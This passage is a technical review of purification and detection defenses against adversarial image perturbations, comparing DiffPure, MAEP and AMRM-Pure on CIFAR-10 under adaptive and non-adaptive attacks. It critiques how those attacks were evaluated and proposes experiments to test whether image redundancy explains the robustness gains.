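The best-known diffusion purifier, DiffPure, adds Gaussian noise to the attacked image and uses a diffusion model to remove it step by step. Choosing the noise level involves a trade-off similar to choosing the mask ratio, because the noise must be strong enough to obscure the perturbation but too much destroys the content that determines the label. DiffPure also changes the image more than MAEP does. Chen and Lu's figures for ImageNet imply that DiffPure typically changes each colour value by about 14 steps out of 255, compared with about 5 for MAEP.

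The table compares purifiers on CIFAR-10 under three kinds of attack. The first column gives the lowest accuracy under attacks that ignore the purifier. Its figures come from Chen and Lu, except those for AMRM-Pure, and the other two columns come from Dou and colleagues. All attacks are limited to 8/255, except possibly for SOAP's first figure, which comes from its original paper. ScoreOpt is related to DiffPure, and SOAP is an older purifier that relies on a task learned without labels.

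| Purifier | Attack ignores the purifier | Approximate gradients | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 63.1% | – | 4.6% |
| ScoreOpt | 80.0% or 89.0%, by version | – | 22.1% |
| DiffPure | 87.1% | 78.5% | 42.2% |
| MAEP | 86.2% | – | – |
| AMRM-Pure, MAE | 76.4% | 78.9% | 40.5% |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | 91.0% | 83.4% | 50.6% |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 93.0% | 85.4% | 62.1% |

The classifiers and attack settings differ between columns, but those differences can't plausibly explain drops of 31 to 67 points from the first column to the last. The MAE version of AMRM-Pure and DiffPure are about equally robust. Dou and colleagues used 512 test images, so sampling error alone is about four points either way.

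MAEP's 86.2% belongs with the figures in the first column and is not comparable with AMRM-Pure's 40.5%. Chen and Lu defend the non-adaptive setting as practical, since a real attacker may not know about the purifier. But that ignorance may offer little protection. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers which individually resist ordinary PGD tend to be sensitive to the same perturbations, so an attacker can compute an attack through one suitable purifier and use it against others. The purifiers tested include DiffPure and MimicDiffusion, both diffusion methods.

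When the approximate attack computes gradients, it replaces the purifier with a simpler function, often one that returns the image unchanged. Against the MAE version of AMRM-Pure, it did slightly worse than an attack that ignored the purifier. This is a sign that the approximate attack is weak, because an attacker who knows about the purifier should do at least as well as one who ignores it.

Even an attack that uses exact gradients may miss weaknesses in AMRM-Pure. As Dou and colleagues describe it, each purification step uses only the sign of a gradient, which a tiny change to the image almost never flips. The exact derivative of the correction is therefore almost always zero, so the attacker can't use it to steer the correction. The usual approximate attack also treats the correction as fixed, so it is unclear why the two results differ by 38 points. Other settings, such as the number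 of steps, may explain the difference. An attack that replaces the sign with a smooth function would be a useful further test and could lower the 40.5%.

### Detecting an attack by erasing and filling in

A defender can also use reconstruction just to detect attacks. An erase-and-inpaint detector deletes random pixels, fills them in from the surrounding pixels, and classifies the image before and after. A change of label suggests an attack, because this process often removes the effect of a finely tuned perturbation but usually doesn't change the label of an ordinary photograph.

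The detector depends on both kinds of redundancy, since the reconstruction has to be accurate and the label has to stay the same despite any errors in it. It raises false alarms when reconstruction changes the label of a clean image. With IMPure as the reconstruction step, this would happen for nearly 13% of the clean photographs that Inception v3 classifies correctly. An attacker can avoid detection by finding a perturbation that produces the same wrong label before and after reconstruction, and smooth changes that survive reconstruction are natural candidates.

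DRAM, which Chen and Lu describe, uses an MAE's reconstruction error as the warning sign, on the assumption that attacked images have different errors from clean ones. An attacker can try to keep that error low. Dou and colleagues tested such an attack on AMRM-Pure, by searching for an image x that minimises

(1 − α) · reconstruction error of x − α · classification loss of x

Raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the classification loss from 0.19 to 4.4, but it also increased the reconstruction error from 0.04 to 0.19. They conclude that the attack's two aims, a high loss and a low error, conflict, which would help a detector. However, the purified MaskDiT system still had an accuracy of 87.2% at α = 0.9, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 4.4. The loss was probably measured on the classifier without the purifier. If so, the attack never tried to fool the complete system, and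 the experiment is little evidence of what a better-informed attacker could do.

### Separating redundancy from other causes

An evaluation must first show that the purifier makes the system more robust. The attack should use gradients through the whole system, average them over enough random masks, and replace any step that hides useful gradients with a smooth one. Accuracy should also fall to zero as the attacker's budget grows, since an attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace the image with another. If it doesn't, the attack is failing for some reason other than the purifier's robustness.

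A masking purifier should also be compared with the same purifier trained on the same attacked images without masking. Chen and Lu made this comparison, but only against a non-adaptive attack. Repeating it with exact gradients would show whether the 1.9-point gain from masking remains under an adaptive attack. Purifiers fine-tuned on attacks should also be compared with a classifier that received a similar amount of adversarial training.

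A further experiment could measure how much accuracy is lost when the network rebuilds hidden patches from perturbed ones. Researchers would attack each test image, hide half of its patches, and have the network rebuild them twice, once from the attacked visible patches and once from the clean versions of those patches. They would then combine each set of rebuilt patches with the same clean visible patches and classify both images. The difference in accuracy between the two versions would be the loss caused by the perturbation's effect on the rebuilt patches. A real defender doesn't have the clean patches, so the accuracy achieved by rebuilding from them is only an upper limit for this kind of reconstruction.

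If redundancy causes the gain, purification should also help more with images whose patches are easier to predict. Researchers could check this by grouping test images according to how accurately an MAE predicts their clean patches, then comparing the gain from purification in each group with the gain from a simple blur. Kersten's measurements show that photographs differ enough in predictability for such a test.

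Robustness depends not only on redundancy in the images but also on how well the network uses it. Dou and colleagues replaced the MAE in AMRM-Pure with an older convolutional network that also learned to fill in missing regions. On the same CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy fell from 40.5% to 6.8%. They attribute the difference to attention, but the two networks may also differ in how accurately they reconstruct clean images. A fair test of attention would compare networks that reconstruct clean images equally well.
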